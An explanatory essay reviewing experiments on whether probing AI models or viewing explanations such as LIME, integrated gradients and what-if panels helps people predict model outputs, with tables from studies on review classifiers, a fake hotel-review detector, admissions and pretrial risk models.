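# Does probing an AI model help people predict what it will do?

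## How prediction of a model is tested

People who take charge of an AI system usually start by trying it out. A loan officer might raise the income on an application to see whether the recommendation changes, and a tester might spend an afternoon asking a chatbot awkward questions. They form a view of how the system behaves from these trials, and rely on it when they decide where to use the system and which of its outputs to check. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, run experiments to test whether such views are accurate. In most of these experiments, a person learns something about a model (the trained program that turns an input into an output), then sees new inputs and predicts what the model will do with them.

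An overseer has to judge all of a model's later behaviour from a few trials. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, pointed out that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. The problem is worse for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they handle so many requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues warned in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a model can answer safely throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is just under 10% in that simulation, and about one in 100,000 for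 someone who holds a hundred conversations.

Trying inputs by hand is therefore a hopeless way to find very rare failures. The person might still learn a pattern that holds for inputs they never tried, and an experiment can test whether they do.

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict it. *Interactive probing* means learning about an AI model by choosing what to try on it. People do this in three ways. They can edit inputs, such as a word in a review or an applicant's age, and watch the output. This requires *query access*, the ability to submit inputs of their choice and see the results. They can ask questions, such as which features mattered most for a decision, and get answers that software computes from the model. Or they can converse with the model, as people do with a chatbot, and each reply is also a sample of the behaviour they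 are trying to predict.

Choosing what to try could help people, since they can investigate whatever puzzles them, but it could also lead them to try only what confirms a hunch. Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reviewed 48 studies of interactive explanations. They found that interactivity raised perceived usefulness and the joint performance of person and AI, but also took more time. The results on overconfidence conflicted. None of these outcomes measures how well people predict the model.

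Predicting a model's output is different from judging whether that output is correct. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguished the two using three functions of an input *x*: the true answer *f(x)*, the model's output *g(x)*, and whether the model errs, meaning *f(x)* ≠ *g(x)*. A person's mental models are their approximations of these functions. *Simulation accuracy*, the share of outputs that a person predicts correctly, compares their approximation of *g* with *g* itself, so it doesn't depend on the true answer. Someone who has noticed that a loan model declines every applicant under 25 will predict those cases perfectly, even if the refusals are unjust. Chen and colleagues also argued that because an explanation derives from *g*, it can teach people about *g*, but they also need some knowledge of the task to see where *g* is wrong.

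*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that predicting a model well does not guarantee catching its mistakes, which is a problem for overseers. Across four experiments, 3,800 people worked with a model that priced New York apartments. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people could see its coefficients. People who saw two features and their coefficients predicted the model's prices best. But when the model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, people who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not. This difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment that added a note flagging unusual apartments, so too much detail on the screen had probably distracted people from the odd floor plan.

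### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The two most common tests of prediction both come from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. For example, they might read a film review and predict whether the model will label it positive. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For example, they might see a review that the model labeled positive and predict whether the model will still label it positive after three words are swapped.

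In Doshi-Velez and Kim's own counterfactual task, people had to say what must change for the model to give a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead had people predict the model's output for a changed input, because predictions are easier to collect and score than edits people devise themselves. They believed that nobody had measured counterfactual simulation for machine-learning models before. That looks doubtful, since participants in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) had already worked out a model's output for an input and then for an altered copy. Hase and Bansal's version is the one still in use, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the pair of tests in their terms.

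Much of this research tests whether explanations improve prediction, so experimenters have to decide when to show them. Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward test presented the explanation along with the test input. But many explanation methods display the model's predicted probability, so participants only have to read off the answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagined an extreme case in which the "explanation" merely encodes the prediction. People would score perfectly with it but learn nothing about how the model works. Experimenters can avoid this problem by showing explanations while people learn and removing them for the test. In a counterfactual test, people may keep the explanation because it concerns the original input, whose output they already know.

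Leaks are hard to prevent completely. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied a cheaper version of the test in which language models replace the human predictors. To keep these stand-ins from solving the task themselves, the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1". They then added a dummy explanation that only named the predicted category, and it beat every genuine explanation method. When the real names were visible, the stand-ins matched the model more than 70% of the time on several datasets without seeing any examples or explanations. Always giving the right answer would have scored only 50%, so the stand-ins apparently shared many of the model's errors. They had at most 15 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Researchers still use stand-ins. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models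 with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains one to approximate how useful explanations are to humans. But a stand-in's score is weak evidence about what a person would learn.

Four kinds of explanation recur in the experiments with people. LIME fits a simple linear model to the system's outputs on many slight variations of one input, and reports which features pushed the output up or down. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a single output among the input's features. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a blank input to the real one. A counterfactual example states a change that would have altered the result. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that twice the income would have brought approval. All four are *local explanations*, which account for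 one output, whereas a *global explanation* describes how the model behaves across all inputs. Pinto and Paquette (2024) note in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that LIME and SHAP work from a simplified approximation of the model. A participant can therefore understand the explanation perfectly and still mispredict the model.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal's participants studied the examples and explanations that the researchers gave them and did no probing, so the experiment is a useful starting point for asking what probing adds.

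The experiment used two neural networks. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and was right 81% of the time. The other predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83% of the time. A participant who ignored the first model and judged every review correctly would therefore match its output on 81% of reviews. Hase and Bansal chose test items so that each model was right on only half of them, which reduced the score from this strategy to 50%. In the counterfactual test, they also made sure that the edit changed the model's output half the time, so that repeating the original output would score 50%.

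They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, showing five features with their weights.
- Anchor, a short rule such as "the review contains this word", under which the model very probably gives the same output.
- Prototype, which points to the most similar known case. It is a predictive model in its own right, whereas the others can explain an existing model.
- Decision Boundary, a series of small edits that ends with the model changing its output.
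- Composite, a combination of the other four.

The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them returned for a second round with a different dataset and method. After exclusions, the researchers had 39 complete or partial tests and 2,166 predictions. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without the examples in view. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the outputs for edited inputs twice, the second time with explanations of the model's outputs for the original inputs.

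The table gives the change in accuracy between the two rounds, in percentage points, with 95% margins. The columns for reviews and income records combine both tests, and the columns for the tests combine both datasets.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8* | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
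| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two starred results, LIME on the income records and Prototype in the counterfactual test, are statistically distinguishable from zero. Even these deserve some caution, because about one in a set of twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will look positive by luck when nothing works. The null results are just as uncertain, because the margins of error in most cells are wide enough to include a gain of ten points. Hase and Bansal also asked readers to treat the numbers cautiously.

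One of their test items shows how an explanation could help. The model had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the funny moment. LIME had identified "funny" and "moment" as the words that led to the label. Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted that the label would stay positive in three of six answers; with LIME or Prototype, they did so in five of six. For another review, Anchor's rule depended only on the word "bittersweet" being present. The edit removed that word, so the rule gave no basis for predicting the new label.

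Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with more correct predictions, as they should if people can recognize a useful explanation. On the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations were among the best rated on both datasets but had no clear effect on accuracy in either.

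Colin and colleagues found a more basic fault in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them, on the same items, so practice alone could have raised the second score. Hase and Bansal's claim that any improvement could only come from the explanations was therefore too strong. In their own study, Colin and colleagues put 1,150 people into separate groups, each seeing one kind of explanation or none. They gave one further group a heat map unrelated to the model, to test whether any picture at all makes people pay more attention.

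The results depended heavily on the task. One image classifier distinguished huskies from wolves using the background, and people who had seen the best heat maps predicted its output correctly 84% of the time after three training sessions, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. Integrated gradients helped people predict a leaf classifier but gave no reliable advantage with the husky classifier. No method helped when the classifier had to distinguish two species of fox and often failed, though failures are presumably what an overseer most wants to predict.

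### Reading a score

An accuracy gain after probing can easily mislead if there is no comparison group. Suppose two groups take two tests in which they predict whether a loan model will output "approve" or "decline". One group probes the model between the tests, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. The other group doesn't probe the model, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, perhaps because it has got used to the task. The first group gained six points and the second gained five, so probing added one point. With a thousand predictions per group, chance alone would move the difference between the final scores by about two points either way, so even that one point may be due to chance.

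Suppose the people who probed were 85% confident in their predictions on average. They were right 66% of the time, so they were overconfident by 19 points. Suppose also that the model outputs "approve" for 70% of the test cases. A person who had never seen the model and answered "approve" every time would score 70% and beat both groups.

To credit probing with an improvement, researchers need a comparison group that takes the same tests without probing. They also need a group that receives the same information passively, ideally by pairing each prober with someone who sees the same inputs and outputs but doesn't choose them. Otherwise, the improvement may come from seeing more examples, which a printed list could also provide. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) includes a similar comparison between people who could hold a dialogue about a model and people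 who read a static explanation. The test cases must be ones that no participant saw during probing, because people could otherwise answer from memory without understanding the model.

Studies should also collect confidence ratings, because overseers will check a prediction they know is a guess but not one they are wrongly confident in. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 with every guess about the model. Hong and Roth (2026) did the same in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which applied the before-and-after design to a language model's answers. A five-point scale can show whether people are more confident when they are right, but measuring a gap like the 19 points above requires participants to state their confidence as a probability.

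Few papers on explainable AI include tests with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on the subject. The title or abstract suggested an evaluation with people in 253 of them. The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had carried one out.

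The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would bring the figure only to 7%, but they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had evaluated with users. Even at one in five, most claims that a method makes AI understandable have no evidence from the people who are supposed to understand it. Not all of the 128 papers provide strong evidence either. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the system explainable. That question measures *perceived understanding*, how well people say they understand a system, and Hase and Bansal's ratings give little reason to think that this tracks how well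 people can predict the system.

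## Editing hotel reviews to learn how a fake-review detector works

Hase and Bansal's participants saw only examples that the researchers picked, but *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2022) let people make their own. Its 173 crowd workers could query a model that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Each person read 30 reviews, guessed the model's label for each, and then reworded the review to push the model towards the other label while its output updated on the screen. Participants made about 7.5 edits per review, so each person saw the model's output for about 225 inputs in 90 minutes, compared with 16 in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

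The reviews come from a collection that Ott, Choi and colleagues started in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). They paid crowd workers a dollar each to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing review in the voice of a guest. The genuine reviews, for the same 20 Chicago hotels, came from TripAdvisor. People are poor at telling the two apart. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right 53%, 57% and 62% of the time. Most of their mistakes were fake reviews that they judged genuine, and one student called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake when half of them were. The collection later gained negative reviews, which people judge slightly more accurately than the positive ones (61% against 57%), according to *Deception detection in text* (2021).

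Arora and colleagues chose the task because people do badly at it. People have little prior knowledge to help them with hotel reviews, unlike film reviews, so if they predict the detector well, it should be because of what they have learned about it. The detectors are right almost 90% of the time and use patterns that few readers would think of. For example, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) notes that fake reviews are less specific about how a place is laid out and use less concrete language.

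This choice limits how far the results generalize. A loan officer who probes a loan model already has ideas about how income and debt should affect its decisions, and can test them one at a time. The participants here had to come up with ideas as well as test them. Even if they failed to learn how the detector works, people might still learn how a model works in a field they know well.

### One review from guess to edit

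On the paper's sample screen, a review of a weekend trip complains that the staff were rude to the writer's family and that the room looked as if nobody had dusted it in ages. The participant gets one guess at the model's label and picks "genuine", but the model labels the review "fake" with about 98% confidence.

The review now appears in an editable box. Highlights mark the words that contributed to the output, according to an explanation method, and here "My" and "family" count towards "fake". The participant first leaves those words alone and changes a sentence about how the rooms "looked" in photographs to say how they "were". Three seconds later, the display still labels the review "fake", with confidence down 1.3 points to 96.8%.

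The example stops there, but the obvious next edit is to replace the highlighted "My family and I" with "We". The rules permit this because the guest's experience stays the same. Inventing an unfriendly receptionist would break the rules, and the researchers rejected submissions that changed the story. The participant keeps editing until the label flips or three minutes run out.

After every two training reviews of this kind, participants got a test review without highlights. They could still edit it and watch the output change. Hase and Bansal's participants had struggled to remember what they learned by the time of the test, and alternating training and test reviews reduced this problem. Everyone earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flipped label.

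### What each group saw

The experiment used two detectors. One was a linear model, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The other was BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. BERT interprets each word based on the words around it, so it has no list of fixed word weights to show people.

The study had seven groups of about 25 people. Each detector had a control group that saw no explanations. A second group for the linear model saw the model's weights as highlights. Two of the BERT groups saw local explanations, one from LIME and one from integrated gradients.

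The last two BERT groups saw explanations from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. Arora and colleagues collected another 13,700 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, recorded BERT's label for each, and trained the linear model to reproduce those labels. Its weights apply to every review, so they work as a global explanation of BERT if the imitation is good. One group saw the weights as highlights. The other also saw fixed lists of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to "genuine" and the 20 that pointed most strongly to "fake".

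The imitation model gave the same label as BERT on 88.2% of the collected reviews. But if nearly all of these reviews were genuine, BERT presumably labelled most of them "genuine", so a model that always answered "genuine" would also have matched it most of the time.

Arora and colleagues calculated simulation accuracy from the participants' guesses and measured their edits in two ways. *Examples flipped* is the share of reviews for which a participant's edits changed the detector's label. *Confidence reduced* is the average fall in the detector's confidence in its original label, which includes the effect of edits that lowered confidence without changing the label. The table shows the results with 95% intervals.

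| Group | Simulation accuracy, all reviews (%) | Training reviews flipped (%) | Test reviews flipped (%) | Confidence reduced at test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, no explanation | 53.1 (50.0 to 57.0) | 8.2 (5.4 to 11.6) | 15.0 (10.8 to 19.4) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.8) |
| Linear model, its own weights | 54.5 (51.0 to 58.0) | 36.7 (24.8 to 49.3) | 16.0 (10.8 to 21.6) | 8.9 (7.2 to 10.6) |
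| BERT, no explanation | 57.1 (54.0 to 61.0) | 15.0 (11.6 to 18.8) | 12.4 (7.6 to 18.1) | 9.2 (6.6 to 11.9) |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 (53.0 to 60.0) | 14.4 (10.5 to 19.5) | 7.7 (4.4 to 11.3) | 6.1 (4.1 to 8.2) |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 (54.0 to 60.0) | 23.6 (19.4 to 28.0) | 13.6 (8.2 to 19.3) | 10.4 (7.7 to 13.3) |
| BERT, imitation model's weights | 60.5 (57.0 to 64.0) | 32.2 (27.1 to 37.3) | 21.3 (15.7 to 27.4) | 14.9 (11.6 to 18.4) |
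| BERT, weights and word lists | 55.7 (51.0 to 60.0) | 40.6 (32.0 to 49.6) | 31.6 (23.2 to 40.8) | 23.6 (19.7 to 27.6) |

### Nobody predicted the detectors well

Simulation accuracy stayed between 53% and 61% in every group, and no explanation reliably raised it. A person could score about this well by ignoring BERT and judging only whether each review is genuine. If this person is right 60% of the time, BERT is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 54% of reviews and both wrong on 4%. The person's judgments would then match BERT's on 58% of reviews, compared with 57.1% accuracy for the BERT control group.

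The measure would have missed much of any learning, though, because it pools all 30 guesses, including the first, which participants made before they had seen the detector do anything. If someone's accuracy rose from 57% to 67% on the last ten reviews, their overall score would go up by only 3.3 points. Pooling is fair for comparing the groups, since nobody saw an explanation until after guessing, but comparing the first ten guesses with the last ten could have shown whether people got better with practice.

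The differences between groups are also uncertain. For people who saw the imitation model's weights without the lists, the estimated gain over the control group was 3.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 8.8, so a useful improvement is possible.

### The word lists helped people change the label

People who had seen the word lists flipped 31.6% of the test reviews (roughly 79 of 250), compared with 12.4% (roughly 31 of 250) for the BERT control group. Arora and colleagues estimate the gain at 18.7 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. It is the only clear gain in flips on the test reviews. The imitation model's highlights alone added 7.3 points, but the interval for that estimate just includes zero. Highlights from integrated gradients helped only while they were on the screen.

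Seeing the linear model's weights also helped people much more in training than at test. People who could see them flipped 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group, but the two groups were almost level on test reviews. Arora and colleagues write that the weights still helped people reduce the model's confidence at test by 3.0 points more than the control group, a difference they call significant at the 5% level. Their table, which is the safer guide, gives 2.9 points with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0 and marks the result as significant only at the 10% level. The abstract's claim that the weights helped at test depends on this one result, so it is weaker than it looks.

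The lists probably worked so much better just because they were easier to remember. Highlights change with every review, whereas the same 40 words stayed in view throughout training. About a fifth of this group's edits added or removed a listed word, and that share did not fall on test reviews, when the lists were gone. However, no group saw a list compiled from LIME or integrated gradients, or a list of the linear model's most heavily weighted words. The improvement may therefore be due to the list format as much as to the imitation model.

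The groups shown highlights tended to edit the highlighted words. The most strongly highlighted fifth of the words received 67% of first substitutions in the LIME group, 51% in the integrated gradients group and 47% in the imitation model group, compared with about 20% if people had chosen at random. The LIME group followed its highlights most closely but had the lowest flip rate at test.

A highlight shows how much credit a method gives a word for the current output, which can differ from the effect of removing the word. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved how wide this gap can be for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods take the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank input, and divide it among the input's features, so the scores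 depend partly on how the model behaves far from that input. Two models can have identical scores for the same input and respond in opposite ways when a feature changes slightly. Someone who must predict that response correctly for every such model, using only the scores, can do no better than guess.

This is a worst-case result, and the proof doesn't cover LIME. The integrated-gradients group also did benefit from its highlights during training. But Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a user can settle such questions without any explanation method by querying the model many times. That supports probing, although a crowd worker wouldn't have the patience to make that many queries in three minutes.

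### Changing an output without being able to predict it

*Steering* a model means changing an input so that the output moves in a chosen direction. It may seem odd that people could get better at steering BERT while still predicting it about as well as a stranger would. The linear model shows how this can happen. Its score for a review is roughly

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

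where *b* is a constant, *x*ᵢ measures how prominent word *i* is in the review, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that word. Say that the label is "fake" when the score is above zero. To predict the label, a person needs the sign of the whole sum, and the fake reviews that Ott and colleagues collected had about 116 words on average. To lower the score, the person needs one word with a positive weight. Taking it out lowers the score by about *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, whatever the other words are.

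A participant can learn to change the model's label without being able to predict it. Suppose they have learned that "my" and "family" together add 0.8 to the score. In one review everything else adds up to −1.5, so the total is −0.7 and the label is "genuine". In another, everything else adds up to −0.3, so the total is 0.5 and the label is "fake". The participant sees the two words in both reviews and guesses "fake" both times, which is wrong for the first. But deleting the words from the second review lowers its score to −0.3 and flips the label. With BERT, the effect of a word also depends on its neighbours, which may be one reason why even the group with the lists failed to flip two thirds of the test reviews.

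People also get more chances when they steer. A prediction was a single guess, while an editor could try seven or eight changes and check the confidence figure after each, so some changes will work by luck. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured the effect of luck in a similar task. They showed people a picture made by an image generator such as DALL-E 3 and gave them five attempts to write a prompt that would reproduce it. A language model then reworded each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the results. With the same number of attempts, this blind rewording produced 52% as much improvement as people did, and with 20 attempts it produced 87% as much.

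Arora and colleagues did not compare the control group with a blind editor, so nobody knows how many of the group's flips came from understanding the detector. The evidence that the word lists helped is stronger, because the control group had the same opportunity for trial and error.

Other experiments have found the same gap between steering and predicting, but also a link between them. In *Prediction, Explanation, and Control* (Tikhonov and DeDeo, 2023), people exchanged emojis with a tiny chatbot that could send four messages and accept two replies. After 45 exchanges, they answered two-option questions about it. On a harder version with more random responses, people who had to choose the reply that would produce a given message were right 69% of the time. People who had to predict the next message were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

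In a later experiment, Tikhonov and DeDeo trained each of 210 people in one skill, with feedback, and tested them on the others. People who had learned to steer the chatbot could also predict it. It is unclear whether the reverse is true, because training in prediction did not carry over according to the abstract but helped with steering according to the results section. *Dynamics of decision-making* describes an experiment by Osman and Speekenbrink in which skill at controlling an outcome carried over to prediction but not the other way round.

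Practice at steering a system can therefore teach people to predict it, at least when the system is small. The chatbot had only eight combinations of message and reply, so someone who tries them all to steer it also learns what they need to predict it. Someone who edits 30 hotel reviews, however, has tried only a tiny fraction of the words that affect BERT's output.

### The missing comparison group

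Arora and colleagues call their finding on prediction a stronger negative result than earlier ones, because explanations didn't help even though participants could test any idea they liked. That is a reasonable claim about explanations, but the result is weak evidence about probing, because all seven groups, including both control groups, could query BERT. No group only read the reviews and labels. The scores were close to the 58% expected from someone who ignores BERT, which hints that probing taught people little about its labels, but that figure is a rough calculation and can't replace a comparison group.

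The three measures also leave out how sure people were of their guesses. Hong and Roth found with GPT-4 that explanations can raise confidence much more than accuracy. A participant who had flipped several labels in a row might well have felt that they understood the detector.

### Imitation models in 2026

Imitation models have become much more faithful since this experiment. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra imitate 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra could only submit made-up patients and read the predictions, much as the crowd workers could only edit reviews. On average, its imitations accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for a simpler imitation of the kind a human analyst would build.

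Liu and Yang planted a flaw, such as a risk factor that worked backwards, in 24 of the models. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check were wrong. Most of the wrong reports described something that was in the model but too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

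A typical imitation by GPT-6 Astra had 128 terms, many of which multiplied two patient characteristics together. The crowd workers who steered BERT most successfully had 40 words to remember and still couldn't predict its labels. Liu and Yang used a program to judge the imitations and did not test whether reading one helps a doctor predict the model.

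## Changing a person's details in a what-if panel

A loan application or a court record has only a few fields to change, unlike a hotel review, which someone can reword in countless ways. A *what-if panel* shows the fields for one case, such as a person's age, income or prior arrests, along with the model's prediction. When the user changes a value, the panel shows the new prediction.

Google offers a free program of this kind, which Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues describe in *The What-If Tool* (2019). In their running example, a neural network predicts from census records whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One person in the data has a capital gain (a profit from selling assets such as shares) of $3,411. The network scores this person 0.336 for high income, below the threshold of 0.5, so it predicts low income. When the user changes the capital gain to $20,000 and runs the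 network again, the score rises to 0.991 and the prediction changes to high income.

A larger capital gain means a higher score, except when the gain is small. The tool can also find the most similar person who received the opposite prediction, who in this case is slightly younger, works longer hours and has a capital gain of $0. A plot of the score against capital gain explains this result. The network treats a small gain as a sign of low income, but doesn't treat a gain of zero that way. About 90% of the people in the data have no capital gain, so a user who tried only larger amounts would be wrong about the most common value.

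Even the plot could miss the dip, because by default it uses ten evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest in the data. With gains of up to about $100,000, the first two points would be at $0 and roughly $11,000, and the dip would fall between them unless the user narrowed the range.

Wexler and colleagues also report some successes. One researcher edited several cases by hand, then noticed in the plots that one feature's line was flat for every case. A previously unnoticed bug had kept that feature from reaching the model. Finding a bug is valuable, but it doesn't show that people who use a panel can predict what the model will do on new cases.

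### The admissions experiment

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested whether they can. Their model sorted applicants to a master's program into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", using 15 attributes such as test scores and grades. It was a linear model, like one of the two hotel-review detectors, trained on 100 invented applicants that two of the researchers had sorted by hand.

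The 199 participants were crowd workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. Two groups could change any attribute in a what-if panel, while two others could only scroll through fixed profiles. In each pair, one group worked with an "open" model, where a bar chart showed how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, and the other with a "closed" model, where only the decision was visible. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

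Everyone then answered 12 questions about the model. In five, people predicted its decision for a profile or picked which of three applicants it would rate highest. In four, they chose which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances, for example 15 more points on the verbal test or 15 more on the quantitative one. In the other three, they said whether raising an attribute would help, hurt or make no difference, but the attribute's name was hidden. Anyone would guess that better grades help, so hiding the name meant that only people who had watched the model could do well on these questions.

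The table gives each group's average, calculated from the differences that Cheng and colleagues report between each group and the control group.

| Group | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles, closed model | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles, open model | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
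| What-if panel, closed model | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| What-if panel, open model | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

With the closed model, people who had the panel answered 1.8 more questions correctly than people who read fixed profiles. With the open model, the difference was 1.5. In groups of about 40, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues put the benefit at about two questions, but that figure fits their other numbers only if the control group is counted as one of the groups with fixed profiles. They also write that people with any of the four displays did better than the control group. But in their table, the gain from fixed profiles of the closed model was only 0.55 questions, with a standard error of 0.45, so it could easily be due to chance.

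This is better evidence for probing than the hotel-review experiment could provide, since some people here saw the model's outputs without being able to choose the inputs. They learned little. Twenty profiles with the model's decisions left people barely ahead of the control group, which itself did about as well as guessing. (If the other questions had as many options as the examples in the paper, a person who picked answers at random would get about 4.5 right.)

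It is less clear why the panel helped. The fixed profiles were selected at random, whereas panel users could create any number of profiles that differed in a single attribute. Such pairs are far more informative, but no group was shown them without choosing them, so we can't tell whether seeing the pairs or choosing them helped. Panel users also spent about twice as long as the control group, although encouraging people to keep looking may be part of the panel's value.

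A bigger problem is that the panel may have been available during the quiz. Cheng and colleagues write that participants explored the display and "then completed a survey", but they also say they measured how long participants spent using the displays "to answer quiz questions". If the panel was still open, participants could have entered the details of the applicant in the question and read off the answer.

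Trust hardly differed between the groups. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such a decision at all, and seeing more of how it worked would not change that.

### Whether a pretest was necessary

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* raises a different objection, that the admissions experiment did not measure people's intuition beforehand and so cannot show conclusively that the displays caused the improvement. People do already have ideas about admissions, and many of those ideas will match the model. But the objection does not hold for the comparison between groups, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

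Suppose that a person's quiz score is the sum of what they could have answered beforehand and what they learned from the display:

score = intuition + learning

Random assignment gives every group the same intuition on average, so subtracting one group's average from another's leaves the difference in learning, plus any chance differences in intuition. The standard error already allows for those chance differences.

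A pretest would have made the estimate more precise. If pretest scores correlated at 0.6 with final scores, adjusting for them would multiply the standard error by √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, reducing it from 0.45 to 0.36. A pretest would also have shown how much each person learned, and whether people with wrong ideas about admissions gained more from the panel. But people get practice at the task from a pretest, and they can learn from it what to look for in the panel. The control group and the hidden attribute names were a reasonable alternative.

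### Deciding with the model's help

People who oversee a model usually have to make decisions with it as well as predict what it will do. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether a what-if panel improves those decisions. They ran three tasks with 1,296 crowd workers each. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, by being arrested again or failing to appear in court. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher.

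A linear model assisted with each task. Liu and colleagues trained the release model only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only on those aged 26 or over, and the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten familiar cases, which resembled the training data, and ten unfamiliar cases, which involved younger defendants or shorter biographies. The researchers expected people to be better at catching the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

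The table shows how often the model and unassisted people were right.

| Task | Model, familiar (%) | People, familiar (%) | Model, unfamiliar (%) | People, unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 68.4 | 60.9 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| Reoffending | 65.5 | 60.0 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| Profession | 84.1 | 63.5 | 76.6 | 68.4 |

Static assistance consisted of the model's prediction and coloured highlights on the important features. Interactive assistance added a "what-if scenario profile", in which people could move sliders for age or prior arrests and pick a different race or offence from a menu. For biographies, they could delete any word. Participants practised on five or six cases and then judged the 20 test cases. Different combinations of assistance in practice and testing were given to six groups, one of which had none.

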